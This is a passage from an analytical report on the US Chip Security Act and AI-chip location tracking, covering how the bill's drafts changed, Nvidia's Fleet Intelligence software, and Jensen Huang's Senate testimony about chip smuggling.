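The location records could be a more tempting target than the software. The fund said companies would keep the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Yet the drafts of July and August 2025 and June 2026 all kept the Secretary's power to maintain a register of covered chips. Anyone who stole the register would learn which organisations had large amounts of computing power, and roughly where.

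Drafts from July 2025 onward partly addressed the problem by allowing on-site inspections or certification by American companies instead of ping-based checks, so a secure site with no internet connection would not have to add one. The June 2026 text also exempted chips in the United States. Nvidia might still find it simpler to install the same software everywhere, which would leave the code on American machines even if their owners never used it.

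### The cost of foreign distrust

Reber's remaining argument applies even if the controls have no flaws and nobody attacks them. He wrote that the mere existence of government backdoors had undermined users' confidence in the Clipper era, and that built-in controls would now "fracture trust in U.S. technology". By the same reasoning, foreign customers might avoid American chips with tracking because they believed Washington was watching them, whether or not it was. Transformer argued that this was Nvidia's real concern, and that the company saw backdoors and tracking as the same threat to its market share.

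In March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, made the case openly in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". He called allies' worries about American technology unfounded, but said some countries had already banned their governments from using certain American software.

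When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it cited the tracking proposal, which was still only a bill. This seemed to support the argument, but the summons is poor evidence about customers outside China. Beijing wanted to help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, a motive that a cloud company in Malaysia does not share. Neither Reber nor Flynn offered better evidence, such as foreign buyers turning down chips with location checks or demanding a discount for them.

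Such buyers would also struggle to find a substitute. People who disliked Clipper could use encryption software instead, but Transformer judged that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were still far behind their American rivals in quality and scale. That limits the immediate risk to Nvidia's sales. In the longer run, governments could still pay for alternatives out of distrust.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that tracking would help American exports. It said that without tracking, Washington must either accept smuggling or restrict sales to countries where it is likely, which also encourages those countries to look for other suppliers. NBC News reported in June 2026 that companies backing the bill had also disputed the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. But the promised benefit depends on the government relaxing its controls for chips with location checks. Under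 the drafts, the Secretary would recommend possible changes, but the government would not have to make any.

Flynn's objection to "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, was stronger. The May 2025 bills had ordered a study of such methods. The August draft did not list them, but Flynn said the version before the committee in March 2026 raised the possibility again. For a company with trade secrets or a government with classified data, revealing its work would be far more serious than revealing its approximate location, and customers would have good reason to distrust a chip that might do so. Huizenga's June 2026 text did not list workload verification either, but it still required the Secretary to study "any other method" considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

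Flynn also accepted that companies might have valid commercial reasons to verify location themselves, but he objected to the government forcing them to. This distinction may reassure some customers, but it should not reassure those who fear Washington most, because an American company must obey American law whether or not Congress passes this bill. Nvidia later took the commercial risk itself when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its location-checking software.

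## Nvidia's tracking software, Huang's testimony and the revised bill, December 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, four months after Reber's post against built-in controls. At first customers could choose whether to install it. By the end of 2026 Nvidia had made it compulsory for some of them, and Congress was close to passing a much-revised Chip Security Act.

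### From an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software also estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

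As announced, the software probably could not have prevented much smuggling. An honest operator might want it to keep an inventory, but a smuggler would not install it. The software fit Reber's exemption because it was optional and under the user's control, which also let dishonest owners avoid it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The announcement set no start date and no penalty for neoclouds that refused. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

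This was a change from August 2025. Fleet Intelligence was no longer optional for these customers, and one of its stated purposes was now to satisfy a government auditor. Nvidia still had not accepted a kill switch, and nothing in its announcement suggests that the software can disable a chip. The main remaining difference from the bill was that Nvidia was imposing the check, rather than Congress.

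Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, mainly gathers performance data, which is more than the bill would initially require. A simple location check needs only a signed reply. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed telemetry (automatic reporting of operating data) among the more invasive measures that an earlier draft of the bill put off until after a feasibility study.

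The requirement also does not cover many possible smugglers. It would not have applied to Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, because his company was in Texas. Nvidia said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some cases the software misses.

### How the bill changed

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines and more choice of methods than the May 2025 bill. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background who wanted a stricter law, quoted the main provisions of the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and compared its deadlines with those in the original bill. In June, Bill Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

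| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 days |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders report "credible information" of diversion or tampering | The rule must require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | The rule may require such reports |
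| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the Secretary of Commerce judges them appropriate | At the Secretary's discretion | At the Secretary's discretion |

The new goal is easier to meet. The June US House text defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. A ping that places a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore could meet the goal by ruling out mainland China, even though it could not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia.

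The May 2025 bill had allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical measures without giving examples. The June text names three methods:

- On-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Attestations, in which an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for every chip. An American company must also show that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
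- Ping-based location verification through a trusted server.

The Secretary may accept other methods and vary the requirements by region and company. An American cloud provider could therefore rely on attestations for its data centres in Europe, while a less familiar company in Southeast Asia might have to use pings.

Rehman objected that the committee's text called only for "periodic" audits, which would let an operator move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors make random visits for this reason. The Secretary could still require surprise audits under this wording, but a rule without them would also comply.

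The changes to reporting could matter more than the longer deadlines. The May 2025 bill left unclear whether a company had to tell BIS about a chip that stopped responding. The committee's text required a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Huizenga's amendment made these reports optional. Without them, an owner could hide a chip from BIS by disconnecting it.

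The amendment also made the basic requirement depend on an assessment, in which the Secretary would have to recommend mechanisms that were technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. The committee's version applied "to the maximum extent practicable", but the later rule under the amendment would apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations", so a Secretary could keep the requirement minimal by recommending very little.

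The Secretary could also waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing powers could not deal with foreign chips that escaped the rules. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, the basic requirement would be due in December 2027. The first study of stronger mechanisms could take until December 2028, and any requirement to adopt them until December 2030.

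### Who influenced the changes

Rehman assumed that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines, mainly pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group for American chipmakers that includes Nvidia. The SIA may have lobbied privately, but Rehman gave no evidence of this, and the one-year deadline appeared months before the SIA's public objections of March 2026. The deadline was already in the U.S. House of Representatives draft dated 15 July 2025, along with the choice of audits or pings, and in the August draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025). If the July date is correct, neither China's summons nor Nvidia's August post can have prompted these changes.

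Industry influence is a better explanation for the changes made between March and June 2026. The SIA had just questioned whether the mandates were feasible, and Huizenga's amendment tied the requirement to a finding of feasibility and made reporting optional. The amendment also required the Secretary to consult companies in the chip supply chain and to "address industry feedback" in later reviews. This evidence is circumstantial, because the amendment does not name the SIA or Nvidia as the reason for any change.

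It is harder to say why the goal narrowed between August 2025 and March 2026. Lobbying could be the reason, but the narrower goal also matches what a ping can prove.

The drafts show even less sign of Chinese influence. None mentions the summons or the alleged backdoors in the H20. The June amendment called for flexibility in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, but that would help lawful buyers in many places and does not address China's accusation.

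### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This described the bill as a whole poorly, since the committee's version also allowed audits, and Nvidia was already inspecting customers' sites. It described pings better, although "untested" was too strong even for them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, cited a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, as the Foundation for American Innovation had in 2025. But a demonstration by a cooperative team does not prove that the method would work on many thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

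In November, Bill Foster cast doubt on the SIA's position. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposals in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the publication's request for comment, Newsroom America reported. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had already released software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

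Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported in June that a group of firms that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology had also endorsed the bill. These firms might gain business from the law. Their experience is also mostly relevant to tracking goods in transit, which is a different problem from checking the location of a chip that has been running in a data centre for two years.

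In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compared tracking methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The paper favoured a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET considered pings more robust than inventory software, inspections by video or mail, and other ways of estimating location. It also expected pings to cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grew.

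CSET concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also found "significant shortcomings" that reduced the method's value and had received too little attention. CSET's conclusion is much more modest than the claim that tracking would stop smuggling. The shortcomings it found are a better reason for caution than the SIA's suggestion that the technology might not work at all.

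The researchers recommended letting companies try different methods before BIS decided whether to require a particular one, which is close to the bill's approach. They also wanted a single entity to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Nvidia's system does not meet the third-party condition if, as Reuters reported, it relies on its own servers. Nvidia profits from selling chips, so it has a commercial reason not to look too hard for diversion by a large customer.

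Foster now wants to go further, and said he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This resembles the start-up lock he proposed in May 2025, and gives some support to the fear that location checks could lead to controls over use. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not stop Congress from passing a separate law.

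### Huang's testimony and the Megaspeed case

Huang publicly accepted that smuggling was happening when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence" of diversion.

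In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. This denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it would still be true if the company had missed obvious warning signs.

Huang also said he had "great confidence" that customers did not send the chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. This can be consistent with his admission, because Nvidia's chips pass through computer manufacturers, data centres and cloud companies, so a direct customer could be honest even if a later buyer was not. But if smuggling works this way, Nvidia's confidence in its own customers is weak evidence of where the chips end up.

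The senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the month after Huang's denial in Taipei. Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where Nvidia's staff felt the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public about diversion, he replied that his earlier statements were "not a lie" because he believed Megaspeed had not sent chips to China. The unopened boxes do not prove otherwise, but they show that Nvidia had reason for concern about a customer within weeks of his broad denial. The testimony does not establish what Huang himself knew in May. He acknowledged that recent media reports had raised more questions and said Nvidia would continue to investigate.

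The case also shows how tracking software could help inspectors. A chip in a sealed box cannot answer a ping, so the software would not have located it. But if Megaspeed had been required to account regularly for every chip it bought, inspectors could have used missing replies to list the chips they needed to ask for. That would work only if someone had the power to demand an explanation.

Jensen Huang's past affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, mattered to the hearing because US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. Warren said the main questions were about national security, not the affair, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

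At the same hearing, Scott raised reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Fleet Intelligence could confirm that those chips were in the right country but could not show who was using them. Nvidia said it was separately applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

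### The bill's route through the NDAA

By July 2026, members of Congress were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, to the NDAA. Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October. In November the three bills were still only being considered for the Senate's version.

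The last approval needed to add all three bills seems to have come on 3 December. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, that Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published earlier that day, still described the measures as under consideration.

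In early December, the Chip Security Act was therefore on course to become law. Leaders expected to release the combined defence bill within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it. Faisal said the tracking provision required "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which would preserve the choice of methods, including some that CSET considered less robust than pings.

President Trump's position was less clear. His administration had proposed exploring location verification in July 2025 but also backed Nvidia's successful effort that year to keep another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the NDAA because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of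 the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over chip exports.
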